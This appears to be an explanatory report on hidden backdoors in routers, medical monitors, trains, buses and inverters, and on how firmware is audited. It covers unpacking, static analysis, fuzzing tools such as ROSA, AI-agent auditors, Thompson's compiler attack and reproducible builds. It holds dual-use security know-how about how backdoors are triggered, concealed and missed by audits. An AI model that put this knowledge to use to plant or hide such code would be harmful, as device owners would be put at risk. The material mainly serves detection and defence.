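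VulnCheck then bought an $88 router on Amazon from a small company in New York to see how far ZBT's products had spread. The router was labeled Deep Orange, but ZBT had made it. Its firmware dated from 2019, before ENDLESSDOORS, and contained two other remote-control programs, which VulnCheck called SPEAKINGSTONE and DARKLANTERN. Baines described them in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* in late August.

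DARKLANTERN waited for incoming commands, and the router's default firewall settings let them in from anywhere on the internet. Anyone who studied the program could pass its access check. Between 18 and 21 August, VulnCheck found 203 devices in 22 countries that answered a harmless identification request, and they reported 16 model names. The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) notes that this figure counts devices that replied, not devices that had been broken into.

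Like ENDLESSDOORS, SPEAKINGSTONE contacted an outside server, but it had more functions. Besides running commands, it could send out the owner's username and password for the internet provider, open a tunnel into the router, and redirect the household's web traffic by changing how the router looked up addresses. Its main server's internet address also appeared in ENDLESSDOORS, which links the two programs. The code also contained a backup domain, split into fragments so that a simple text search would miss it. Nobody owned that domain, so VulnCheck registered it, and routers immediately began reporting to VulnCheck.

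By 21 August, 392 devices had reported in, 390 of them in China. Most were a single model, apparently one that the operator China Mobile supplies to its customers. Baines concluded that this was domestic Chinese surveillance technology that had ended up in routers sold to Americans. The location data alone can't support that conclusion, because internet providers in many countries manage their customers' routers remotely and can change some of the same settings. The concealed address and the program's ability to send away passwords make ordinary remote management a less likely explanation, but they don't show who ordered the program. The firmware on the New York router came from another Chinese company, MoreQuick, which could have added the program before ZBT sold the hardware.

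The backup domain undermined Zbtlink's assurance that nobody had ever used ENDLESSDOORS for unauthorised access. Baines replied that the company couldn't know this, because it did not control who could use these programs. VulnCheck had just gained a route into hundreds of routers by registering a domain name.

An owner has no easy way to tell whether a particular router is affected. ZBT's hardware is sold under many brands, and some of those products are unaffected. VulnCheck found none of the three programs in the firmware it examined from MOFI, a Canadian company that writes its own software for ZBT hardware. The Hacker News advised checking the model number rather than the brand, but noted that the records for the two older programs don't show whether unlisted firmware versions are affected. Someone who can log in to the router can disable the known program, but Baines recommended replacing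 the router because the owner would still have to trust the rest of the firmware.

### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays a patient's vital signs, including heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. An outside researcher noticed unusual network traffic, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) looked into while checking a proposed fix for another flaw. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function that contacted a fixed internet address, copied whatever files it found there and overwrote the monitor's programs with them. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital.

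CISA considered the function very unlikely to be an update feature, because it did not check whether the files were genuine and kept no record of what it had replaced. Using an IP address instead of a domain name could also have given the maker some deniability. In a simulated network with an invented patient, the monitor began sending medical readings to the same address as soon as it started up. CISA never saw a reply from the real address.

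The security firm Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and read the firmware. It found the same dangerous function but reached a different conclusion in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*. Contec and companies that resold the monitor had printed the supposedly secret address in their manuals, with instructions to assign it to the hospital's own central computer, which collects readings from all the bedside monitors. If a hospital followed these instructions, the data and the updates would stay inside the building.

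On this reading, Contec's mistake was to choose a public internet address that already belonged to someone else instead of one reserved for private networks. A monitor in a hospital with a different set-up could then try to send its data to the university. Claroty could start the file-copying function only by pressing a button on the monitor during start-up, which would be unusual for a remote backdoor. The public vulnerability record now also supports the idea of a badly made update feature. Since a revision in March 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-0626* (2025) has stated that the function runs when someone tries to update the device from the user menu.

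Claroty's argument that Contec meant no harm is the stronger one. CISA showed that the function broke the usual rules for safe updates, but careless programmers break those rules too, and the manual prints the address, which a maker trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. CISA was still right to warn hospitals, because Claroty had demonstrated in 2022 that an attacker who impersonated the address could install programs on the monitor and falsify a patient's readings, which would be just as dangerous whatever Contec intended.

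In December 2024, Contec sent CISA a revised version meant to fix the problem. It left the network connection off at start-up, but the suspicious function turned it on again. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, announced a patch in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (July 2025). The patch removed networking altogether, so staff could read the monitor only at the bedside. The FDA told patients and health care providers not to install it themselves because installation required specialist skills.

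### Yutong buses and solar inverters

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. It ran the tests underground, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter announced that Yutong could update its bus's software and diagnose faults over the mobile network, and that this access included the systems controlling the battery and power supply. In theory, the maker could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

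Ruter did not find that anyone in China could drive the buses, although some headlines suggested this. It also reported that the cameras had no internet connection. Yutong responded that it used vehicle data for maintenance and improvement and stored the data from European vehicles in Frankfurt.

Ruter's announcement gave no sign of a disguised program or a secret trigger. The test showed what a maker can do through an ordinary service feature, and any maker that can replace a vehicle's software remotely has similar power over it. Operators still have good reason to be concerned, because a government could order the maker to use that power or an intruder could gain access to it. Ruter responded by planning stricter purchasing requirements and a way to delay and inspect updates before they reach the bus. Both measures would be just as sensible for a European bus with the same connection.

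The evidence about solar inverters was much weaker. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form the electricity grid uses, and many have a data connection so the owner or maker can monitor them. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American specialists had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and batteries and found communication equipment, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not list. Its two unnamed sources would not identify the manufacturers, and Reuters could not determine how many devices were involved.

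A cellular radio can be a normal part of an inverter. An undocumented one is dangerous because it bypasses the owner's firewall, which monitors only the connections the owner knows about. A command that switched off enough inverters at once could destabilise a grid. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that such functions might have been included without malicious intent, but that buyers needed to know what their equipment could do.

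In September 2025, Reuters reported on a US Federal Highway Administration note that warned of undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems used along roads. This made the radios' existence more credible. But outsiders still had no model to buy and examine, so they could not tell whether the radios were active, whom they contacted or whether a supplier had merely fitted the same circuit board to several products. Readers can do little except trust the people behind the inverter reports, whereas anyone could download the Zbtlink firmware and examine it.

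### Software that recognised a workshop or a test

In 2022 several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag refused to start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS could find nothing wrong and hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers. They read the software out of the trains' control computers and found instructions that disabled a train under certain conditions. Some versions contained the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors and locked a train that had spent days at one of them. Others disabled the train when a component was replaced or when the train had stood still for a long time.

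Nobody had to send these trains a command to disable them. In Thomas and Francillon's terms for backdoors, the input source was the train's own satellite positioning, the trigger was a long stay at a rival's workshop, and the payload was immobilizing the train. Monitoring the network for suspicious connections would not have detected this mechanism.

Newag denied installing the locks, suggested that hackers had interfered with the software, and sued the researchers and SPS. But the coordinates are strong evidence that somebody planted the function, because there is no engineering reason to make a train break down at a competitor's address. They also suggest a commercial motive, since the locks made independent repairers look incompetent. Code analysis can't establish who ordered the locks, or at which company, so investigators need development records or witnesses.

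In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the emissions of diesel cars while driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that met the US limits in the laboratory emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. After the researchers published their report in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions for more than a year. In September 2015 it admitted that it had installed software to cheat the emissions test.

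According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software detected official tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, a car follows a fixed speed schedule on rollers while its steering wheel stays almost still. When the inputs matched a test, the software turned on the full emission controls. In normal driving it reduced them, and emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

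This was hidden functionality rather than a backdoor, because it gave nobody control of the car. It is relevant here because the software passed official tests for years by detecting when the car was being tested and making it comply. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more clean results. The researchers exposed the software by measuring the cars in conditions the programmers had not prepared for. Measurements alone could not establish intent, but the guilty plea later did.

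### Two alarms that went too far

In 2025, Tarlogic announced that it had found a "backdoor" in the ESP32 wireless chip. The "backdoor" was a set of commands that had to come from software already running on the device or from something connected to it by wire. The announcement caused alarm because Espressif had sold more than a billion of the chips, and many readers wrongly thought a stranger could take over a device by Bluetooth. Espressif stated that nobody could trigger the commands by radio or over the internet, and it promised an update to remove access to them.

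The commands were real, but the claim about access was wrong. Checking who can issue the commands, and what they can do afterwards that they couldn't do before, would have revealed the mistake.

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added a chip about the size of a grain of rice to circuit boards during their manufacture for Supermicro, an American maker of computer servers. The magazine cited 17 unnamed sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the statements from Apple and Amazon.

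Such an attack is technically possible. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins showed that he could add a tiny chip to a commercial firewall, using about $200 worth of equipment, and give himself access to it. But his demonstration doesn't show that the attack Bloomberg described took place. If thousands of altered servers had been in use, one should eventually have reached an independent laboratory, and nobody has publicly produced a board with the chip on it.

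Bloomberg never retracted the story, and in 2021 it published a second one with more sources and the same gap. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside firm it had hired had tested samples of its boards, including some of the types described in the first article, and found no malicious hardware. That result is evidence against a widespread operation, but the samples would almost certainly have missed a few altered boards sent to selected customers.

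## How is firmware searched for hidden functions?

To search firmware, auditors copy it from a device, unpack it, read the programs inside, and then run them to see what they do. They usually work in roughly that order, but the field has no standard procedure. *Multi-LLM Energy Reasoning for Binary-Free Zero-Day IoT Detection* (2025) lists this among the field's obstacles, along with makers' proprietary file formats and the difficulty of imitating a device's hardware accurately enough to run its software elsewhere.

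### Obtaining and opening the firmware

The easiest way to get a device's firmware is to download it from the maker's website, as Baines did for the Zbtlink routers. If the maker publishes nothing, an auditor can capture an update on its way to the device, or open the device and read the memory chip, as Claroty did with the Contec monitor. Reading the chip takes more skill but gives better evidence, because the file on a website may not be the one the factory installed.

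One device can also contain several pieces of firmware. The Hypershell X, a motorised exoskeleton that helps people walk, has a main board and two motor controllers, each with its own processor, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Someone who copies only the main board's memory will miss the programs that drive the motors.

The copy is usually a single file containing a start-up program, an operating system and a compressed collection of other files. Unpacking tools recognise the common formats and restore the original folders, but they often fail on formats a maker has invented. Some firmware has no folders to restore. InfoconDB's *Using Static Binary Analysis to Find Vulnerabilities and Backdoors in Firmware*, a conference talk summary, explains that firmware is often one program that runs directly on the hardware without an operating system. In that case, the auditor has to examine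 the machine code directly.

Encryption can end the audit at this point. Unitree encrypts the updates for its robots, but in February 2026 the hacker group AHA! reported that the protection was weak. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry for CVE-2026-1442, the key material protecting the encryption was available to an attacker or "anyone paying attention". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) classifies the flaw as a hard-coded cryptographic key and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was offering on 26 February 2026.

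Weak encryption helps auditors, as it helped Laflamme study the G1, but it also puts owners at risk, because someone who can decrypt an update, change it and encrypt it again may be able to make a file that the robot trusts. When AHA! published the flaw, nobody had publicly documented a way to get such a file into a robot without the owner's knowledge. An attacker would presumably have needed the owner's help, time alone with the robot or another flaw.

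A digital signature protects an update from tampering by showing who made it, while encryption only keeps the file secret. The maker signs with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which nobody can use to forge one. A maker could therefore publish its firmware for anyone to read and still have its robots reject altered copies. Companies may also encrypt firmware to hide their designs from competitors. But if the key is easy to extract, a determined attacker can read the file anyway, and encryption mainly keeps out auditors with little time.

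### Components, start-up services and passwords

Once the files are unpacked, the auditor lists the software components and their versions and looks them up in databases of known flaws. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) names outdated libraries as one of four common weaknesses in firmware, along with built-in passwords and keys, configuration files that expose a service, and services such as file transfer that an outsider can reach.

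Device makers reuse a lot of software, which reduces the work of searching firmware. Toterhi's mass search of firmware, presented in 2018 as *Hunting for Backdoors in IoT Firmware at Unprecedented Scale*, found that 91.7% of one group of security-significant files were duplicates. An auditor who has already examined a file can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint and skip it.

A component list helps analysts find old, known flaws but is poor at revealing new or deliberate ones. Someone who adds a backdoor to a library can leave its name and version number unchanged. A trained AI model appears in the list as one large file of numbers, which analysts cannot interpret with the methods in this section.

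The auditor next checks the list of programs that start with the device. A remote-control program is only useful while it is running, so whoever installs one will usually make it start automatically, as with the Unitree Go1's tunnel and the program in the Zbtlink routers. For each program on the list, the auditor asks what it is for, whether the manual mentions it, what privileges it has and whether it communicates with anything outside the device. This check catches separate programs but misses a few extra lines of code inside a program that belongs there, such as the web server behind a router's settings page.

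The auditor also searches the files for passwords and keys. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that every Hookii Neomow robot lawnmower contained the same login details for the maker's message server. The server still had its default administrator password, and together these mistakes gave access to 267 connected robots.

Not every built-in password is a backdoor. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) re-examined a supposed backdoor that earlier research had described in TRENDnet firmware, and found only a harmless workaround for users who had left their login details empty. A text search can also miss text that does belong to a backdoor, such as SPEAKINGSTONE's fragmented backup domain, and many backdoors don't depend on stored text.

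### Reading programs without running them

Most firmware arrives as machine code, the instructions a processor runs. A compiler produces this code from a more readable language that programmers write in, discarding most of the names and structure. A disassembler turns the machine code back into a list of individual instructions. A decompiler then tries to reconstruct something like the original program, but with meaningless labels in place of the programmer's descriptive names.

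Auditors usually look for the places where a program does something powerful, such as running a command or granting access, instead of reading all the code. They then trace backwards from each place to find where its input comes from. If a command can arrive over the network and reach one of those places without a password check, they have found either a backdoor or a serious vulnerability.

The main difficulty of static analysis is volume, since one program can have thousands of functions and a backdoor may take up a dozen lines. Automated rules help, but broad rules produce many false alarms and narrow ones miss anything unusual. Code that rewrites itself while running is even harder to analyze. Kokkonis and colleagues mention this trick in the backdoor discovered in 2024 in xz, a widely used open-source compression tool.

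The results also depend on the tools. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, tried to open a 50-megabyte web server written in Go. Ghidra, a free decompiler created by the US National Security Agency, took 40 minutes to load it and then gave incorrect results. The commercial tool IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code. An auditor with only Ghidra might have missed a backdoor that was easy to see in IDA Pro.

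### Running the software and recording its connections

Running the software shows what it does, including behaviour that an auditor overlooked or misread in the code. The auditor can use the real device or an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor on an ordinary computer. An emulator makes it easy to pause the software, inspect its memory and run many copies at once.

Software that expects particular hardware is hard to emulate. If a robot's control program can't detect its camera or motor controllers, it may stop or behave differently. Kokkonis and colleagues had to leave out two suspected backdoors from old surveillance recorders because they could not supply the libraries and hardware the programs needed. Testing on the real device avoids this problem, but it is slower and makes it harder to observe what the software is doing. A robot may also move during testing if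 it receives unexpected commands.

The auditor then connects the device to an isolated network and records every connection it makes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the Hookii mower this way. In one session, the mower sent 8,472 unencrypted packets, about 567 kilobytes in all, to the maker's server, including its GPS position every 30 seconds. They found no setting for refusing the data collection.

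The mower also had a cellular modem that bypassed the home router, and the owner had no documented way to turn it off. Auditors therefore have to search for radio hardware and monitor each radio separately.

Even a complete recording of a device's traffic covers only the test period. The program in the Zbtlink routers tried to make contact about every 35 seconds, so a one-minute recording would have caught it. A recording would probably miss a program that makes contact once a year or only after receiving a trigger. If the traffic is encrypted, as the Unitree G1's was, the auditor also has to record it inside the device.

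### Automated searches for backdoors

Because manual audits are slow, researchers have tried to automate the search for backdoors since at least 2013. *Firmalice* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that looks for ways to bypass a login. A person first marks a point in the program that only a logged-in user should reach. The tool then uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and collects the conditions the input must meet to follow each path to that point. If an attacker could work out a suitable input without knowing a legitimate password, the login can be bypassed.

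*Firmalice* detected backdoors in two of the three commercial devices whose firmware it was tested on. It determined that an attacker could not exploit the backdoor in the third without knowing a set of login details. Three devices are too few to give a meaningful detection rate. The tool also depends on a person finding the right point in the program, which can be much of the work.

A group that included Thomas, co-author of the four-part definition of a backdoor, produced two tools in 2017, HumIDIFy and Stringer. HumIDIFy uses machine learning to predict what kind of program it is examining, such as a web server, and compares the program's abilities with a profile written by an expert. It would flag a web server that used an unexpected network protocol but would miss one with a secret built-in password, because checking passwords is part of a web server's normal job. Stringer looks for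 fixed pieces of text in a program that might be part of a trigger. It is very fast, but when Kokkonis and colleagues tested it on 17 backdoors, it found only four and left an average of 308 pieces of text per program for a person to check.

The tool ROSA is based on fuzzing, a form of automated testing that runs a program on many semi-random inputs. The fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and makes further changes to those. This can be far more efficient than blind guessing. For example, if a program compares its input directly with a 128-bit secret value, blind guessing would practically never find that value. A fuzzer that can detect the comparison and split it into 16 single bytes needs at most 256 guesses for each byte, or 4,096 in all.

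Fuzzers normally look for crashes, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one. ROSA instead looks for similar inputs that have different effects. For example, if a thousand wrong passwords produce an error message and another wrong password opens a command window, that password is worth investigating.

ROSA spends the first minute collecting sample inputs that represent the program's normal behaviour. It then runs the fuzzer for hours and compares each new input with the most similar sample. It turns each run into two rows of ones and zeros. Row E records which steps the run took between parts of the program, and row S records which kinds of request it made to the operating system, such as reading a file. The distance d between two rows is the number of positions where they differ. For a new input x, ROSA picks the sample r with the smallest d(E(x), E(r)) and normally raises an alarm if d(S(x),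 S(r)) is greater than zero. An alarm means that the two inputs took nearly the same route through the program, but one made a kind of request to the operating system that the other did not.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on seven real backdoors and ten artificial ones. The real ones came from routers and from open-source projects that attackers had tampered with. A researcher who had not worked on the tool planted most of the artificial ones. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 runs (87%), each lasting up to eight hours. The successful runs averaged about an hour and a half. An expert had to check about seven alarms per program, at roughly two minutes each.

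ROSA found all 17 backdoors, but it needed help with the one in a Belkin router. With standard starting inputs, it missed that backdoor in all ten runs. It found the backdoor in seven of ten further runs after the researchers supplied starting inputs aimed at the part of the program that handles web addresses. In each of the first ten runs, an expert would have checked about four false alarms, found nothing wrong, and had no reason to treat the router differently from a clean one.

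Whenever the fuzzer found the trigger, ROSA detected the backdoor. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer didn't find it. The method is therefore good at detecting a backdoor once it is triggered, but weaker at triggering it. Kokkonis and colleagues left the xz backdoor out of the test because it responds only to a message signed with the attacker's private key. The fuzzer can't work out a valid signature byte by byte, because it can't tell when a guess is nearly correct.

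ROSA also ran only on Linux programs for the type of processor found in most PCs, and the researchers had to adapt several backdoors from other devices before testing them. The 87% success rate applies to known backdoors that could be made to run in a laboratory and had triggers a fuzzer might find, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how likely ROSA would be to find a backdoor in an unfamiliar robot.

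### AI agents as auditors

AI agents can now do much of the reading that used to require a specialist. Grabowski and colleagues measured this with BinaryAudit, a set of tests that the company Quesma published in February 2026. One contributor was Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector, the group that investigated the Newag trains. The team planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled the programs and removed labels that would have made the code easier to read. The agents received the machine code and free analysis tools. In most tests they had to decide whether a program contained a backdoor and, if so, identify the function it was in.

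The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. The researchers thought a skilled person could spot these backdoors without much trouble. In one case, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, took five minutes to find that a web server's library could run system commands, trace the function responsible and identify it as a backdoor.

Opus 4.6 failed to recognize the backdoor in another program, even though it found the function containing it. It saw that the function ran a command but assumed this was a normal feature. It never checked where the command came from, which was a message that anyone on the network could send. After suspicious code is found, someone still has to judge correctly whether it belongs in the program.

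False alarms were a bigger problem. Across the models tested, agents reported a non-existent backdoor or other problem in 28% of tests on clean programs. If a tool with a 49% detection rate and a 28% false-alarm rate were used on 1,000 programs, ten of which had backdoors, it would find about five of the ten and wrongly flag about 277 clean programs. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

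Later results look better. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, lists a 46% success rate with no false alarms for one version of GPT-5.2-Codex. This makes it much more useful for auditing than a model that finds slightly more backdoors but often flags clean software. Still, Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 300,000 clean programs with no false alarms, and the benchmark has only 33 tasks. The page has no scores for Claude Mythos 5 or 5.2, Anthropic's newer and much stronger models.

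Anthropic tested those models on logic bugs, which *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Like backdoors, these bugs rarely cause a crash. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave the model the source code from before each repair. To succeed, the model had to produce an input that made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently.

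Without hints, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reading the code and testing its own ideas. With the same method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. AI-assisted fuzzing and symbolic execution found none. When told which rule the software was supposed to follow, Mythos 5 found 20 bugs, and it found all 21 when it tried to prove the code correct.

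That last result is encouraging for backdoor audits, because an auditor often knows the most important rules in advance, such as that nobody should gain root access without logging in. But these bugs were accidental, and the model had readable source code. Firmware auditors usually have only machine code, and whoever planted a backdoor may have tried to disguise it, so neither 11 nor 20 out of 21 can serve as a detection rate for backdoors.

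AI auditors also seem to raise fewer false alarms than they did at the start of 2026, at least on open-source software. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of the possible vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview had reported in open-source projects and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Nobody outside Anthropic had yet reviewed the other 21,119. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the main developer of radare2 describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner and spotting no false positives. Suspect firmware could exploit flaws in radare2, one of the free tools the BinaryAudit agents used, so auditors would be wise to open such firmware on an isolated computer.

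The most direct evidence about robots comes from a March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. They gave an AI agent called CAI access to three consumer robots and told it only the products' names. It looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and built demonstration attacks, while human operators guided it and stepped in for safety. They reported 38 vulnerabilities: nine in the Hookii mower, 12 in the Hypershell exoskeleton and 17 in the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a co-author of the study, lists 30 of them as high or critical in severity.

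The work took about seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not run a controlled trial. The estimate implies an average of 11 hours per robot, but an outside human team assessed the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. Alias Robotics, which employs several of the researchers, also develops CAI and sells security software for robots, so it benefits from a large difference. Even so, a first check of a home robot that takes an afternoon would be quick enough for a consumer organisation or a large buyer to do routinely.

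Most of what CAI found was poorly protected rather than hidden. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from any device in range, and the window cleaner accepted new firmware without checking a signature. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the basic login failures to makers not considering security during development. They confirmed many of the flaws with working demonstrations, but two in the exoskeleton were identified only by reading code. Nobody knows how many flaws CAI missed, or whether it would have detected a carefully disguised backdoor.

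### What lies outside the firmware

A firmware audit can show that a robot accepts commands from its maker's servers, but not who can send commands through them. SharkNinja fixed the flaw in its vacuums entirely in the cloud, so an audit of their firmware would have given the same result before and after the fix.

Auditors can test part of a cloud service from outside using their own accounts and devices, as Laflamme did with Unitree's. Testing a live service can affect other customers, and doing so without permission may be illegal. An outside test also can't show who inside the company has access.

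An audit of the current firmware also cannot cover future updates. The auditor can compare each new version with the last and examine only the parts that changed, and AI agents should make this much cheaper. But many devices install updates automatically, so a harmful update could be running in people's homes before anyone has examined it. The maker, or someone who had stolen its signing key, could also send a special version to a single customer, and an auditor who studied only the public release would never see it.

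## How can a buyer know that the device runs the code that was checked?

A buyer can't see which code a device is running, but a series of checks can link the source code an auditor read to the software the device has loaded. Every check requires the buyer to trust something, such as a signing key or a chip.

Suppose a robot maker lets a laboratory read all its source code, and the laboratory finds no backdoor. The robots in the shops run machine code that a compiler produced from some version of that source code. The maker may have compiled a different version from the one the laboratory read, or someone may have tampered with the computer that did the compiling. The compiler itself may have added a backdoor.

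### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the last possibility in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He explained how someone could alter a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The compiled program would accept a secret password as well as the user's own, but its source code would look normal.

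Anyone who read the compiler's source code would still see the alteration. Thompson's second step removed that evidence. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to build the new one. Thompson's altered compiler also recognised the compiler's own source code and added both alterations to any new compiler it built. He could then delete both alterations from the source code. The clean source code would keep producing altered compilers, which would put the backdoor into the login program.

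Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect anyone from untrusted code. His argument applies less to an auditor who reads machine code, because the backdoor has to be in that code for the device to run it. But machine code is much harder to read, and Thompson pointed out that someone could hide a backdoor in the same way at lower levels, down to the instructions built into a processor.

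### Checking one compiler with another

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published an answer in 2005 and expanded it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the suspect one. The tester needs the suspect compiler's source code, s, and its machine code, a, which the supplier says came from compiling s with an earlier copy of the same compiler. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, T, that can handle the same language. The test then has three steps:

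1. Compile s with T. The result, b, is a working compiler. Its machine code will differ from a, because T translates in its own way, but b should behave as s describes.
2. Compile s again, this time with b. Call the result c.
3. Compare c with a, bit by bit.

If nobody has tampered with anything, c and a should be identical, because each is what a compiler that follows the rules in s produces when it compiles s. If a contains Thompson's alterations and T does not, b and c will not contain them, so c will differ from a.

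The method assumes that T compiles s correctly and contains no backdoor that affects this job, although T can have other faults. It also assumes that compiling the same source twice gives the same file, and that the tester has the complete source code and a computer and comparison program that nobody has corrupted. Wheeler proved that under such assumptions a match means the machine code corresponds to the source, but a match doesn't show that the source is harmless.

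A mismatch is harder to interpret because ordinary compiler bugs can also cause one, as happened with a small C compiler in Wheeler's early tests. He later applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one, and the test exposed the corruption. An attacker could still defeat the test by corrupting T in a matching way, but the tester chooses T and can repeat the test with other compilers.

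### From source code to a running robot

Diverse double-compiling deals with the compiler, and reproducible builds deal with the rest of the software. Several people compile the same source code on separate computers and compare fingerprints of the results. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint under a modern method such as SHA-256. If a laboratory, a university and the maker all get the same fingerprint, a tampered computer at the maker is unlikely to have added anything.

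Getting identical files from separate builds takes some preparation, because build tools often put the date or a folder name into the finished file. The participants also have to trust that they started from the code the auditor read. The backdoor in xz, the compression tool, relied on a build script that was in the release archive but not in the project's public code repository. People who rebuilt xz from the archive could have produced identical files that all contained the backdoor.

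The maker then signs the finished file, so the buyer must trust everyone with access to the signing key not to sign something else. A public log of every release's fingerprint partly addresses this. If robots install only updates whose fingerprints are in the log, the maker can't secretly send a special version to one customer, because outsiders would see an extra entry and could ask what it was.

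Secure boot makes the device check its software's signatures when it starts. A small program stored permanently in the main chip runs first and uses a public key, which the factory fixed in the hardware, to check the next program's signature. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The buyer has to trust the chip, the permanent program and every later program that checks another. Secure boot can stop a thief or a repairer from installing other software, but it doesn't restrain the maker, who can sign any software.

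Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software the robot has loaded. A protected part of the chip records the fingerprint of each program as it loads. The person checking sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the list of fingerprints, using a private key unique to the device. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old report. If the fingerprints match those from the laboratory's reproducible build, the person checking can trace the software on this particular robot back to its source code.

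That link still depends on the chip and on the factory that gave it its private key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open security-chip design, excludes both manufacturing security and attacks that involve opening the chip's package. Attestation normally covers only what the robot loaded at start-up, so the recorded fingerprint stays the same if an intruder later takes over a running program through a vulnerability.

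### The British centre that examined Huawei's code

The best-documented attempt to match source code to installed equipment took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened the centre in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the government's dealings with it and decided which products mattered. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the centre every year.

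The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) reports that in 2019 the centre completed 42 evaluations of individual products and four of operators' installations, covering early 5G radio equipment, a fixed network and a 4G core network. The centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. At the end of the year it had 39 staff, who generally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

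The centre held Huawei's source code, but that didn't establish what was running in British networks. The board, quoted by the telecommunications risk website Commsrisk, said the NCSC wanted every product to have repeatable builds, so that the centre could routinely show that the installed file matched one compiled from that code. Huawei's way of building software made this difficult. The board's 2019 report criticised the company's use of outdated tools, some of which did not produce the same output each time.

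In 2019 the centre produced five reports on this matching problem, which the board calls "binary equivalence", as part of extra work the NCSC had requested. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded the expected progress on it in 2020. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security.

The board's conclusions became more cautious. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) said that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Its *2018 Annual Report* (2018) offered "only limited assurance" that the risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term, and the board used similar words in the next two reports.

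"Limited assurance" meant that poor engineering made the long-term risks hard to manage, not that the centre had found a backdoor. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), noted that the board's 2019 report did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference. The board's 2020 report added that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before.

Huawei owns the centre, which is a reason to doubt the centre's independence. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited that independence every year and found no major concerns in 2019. In 2020, however, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and the HCSEC Oversight Board objected.

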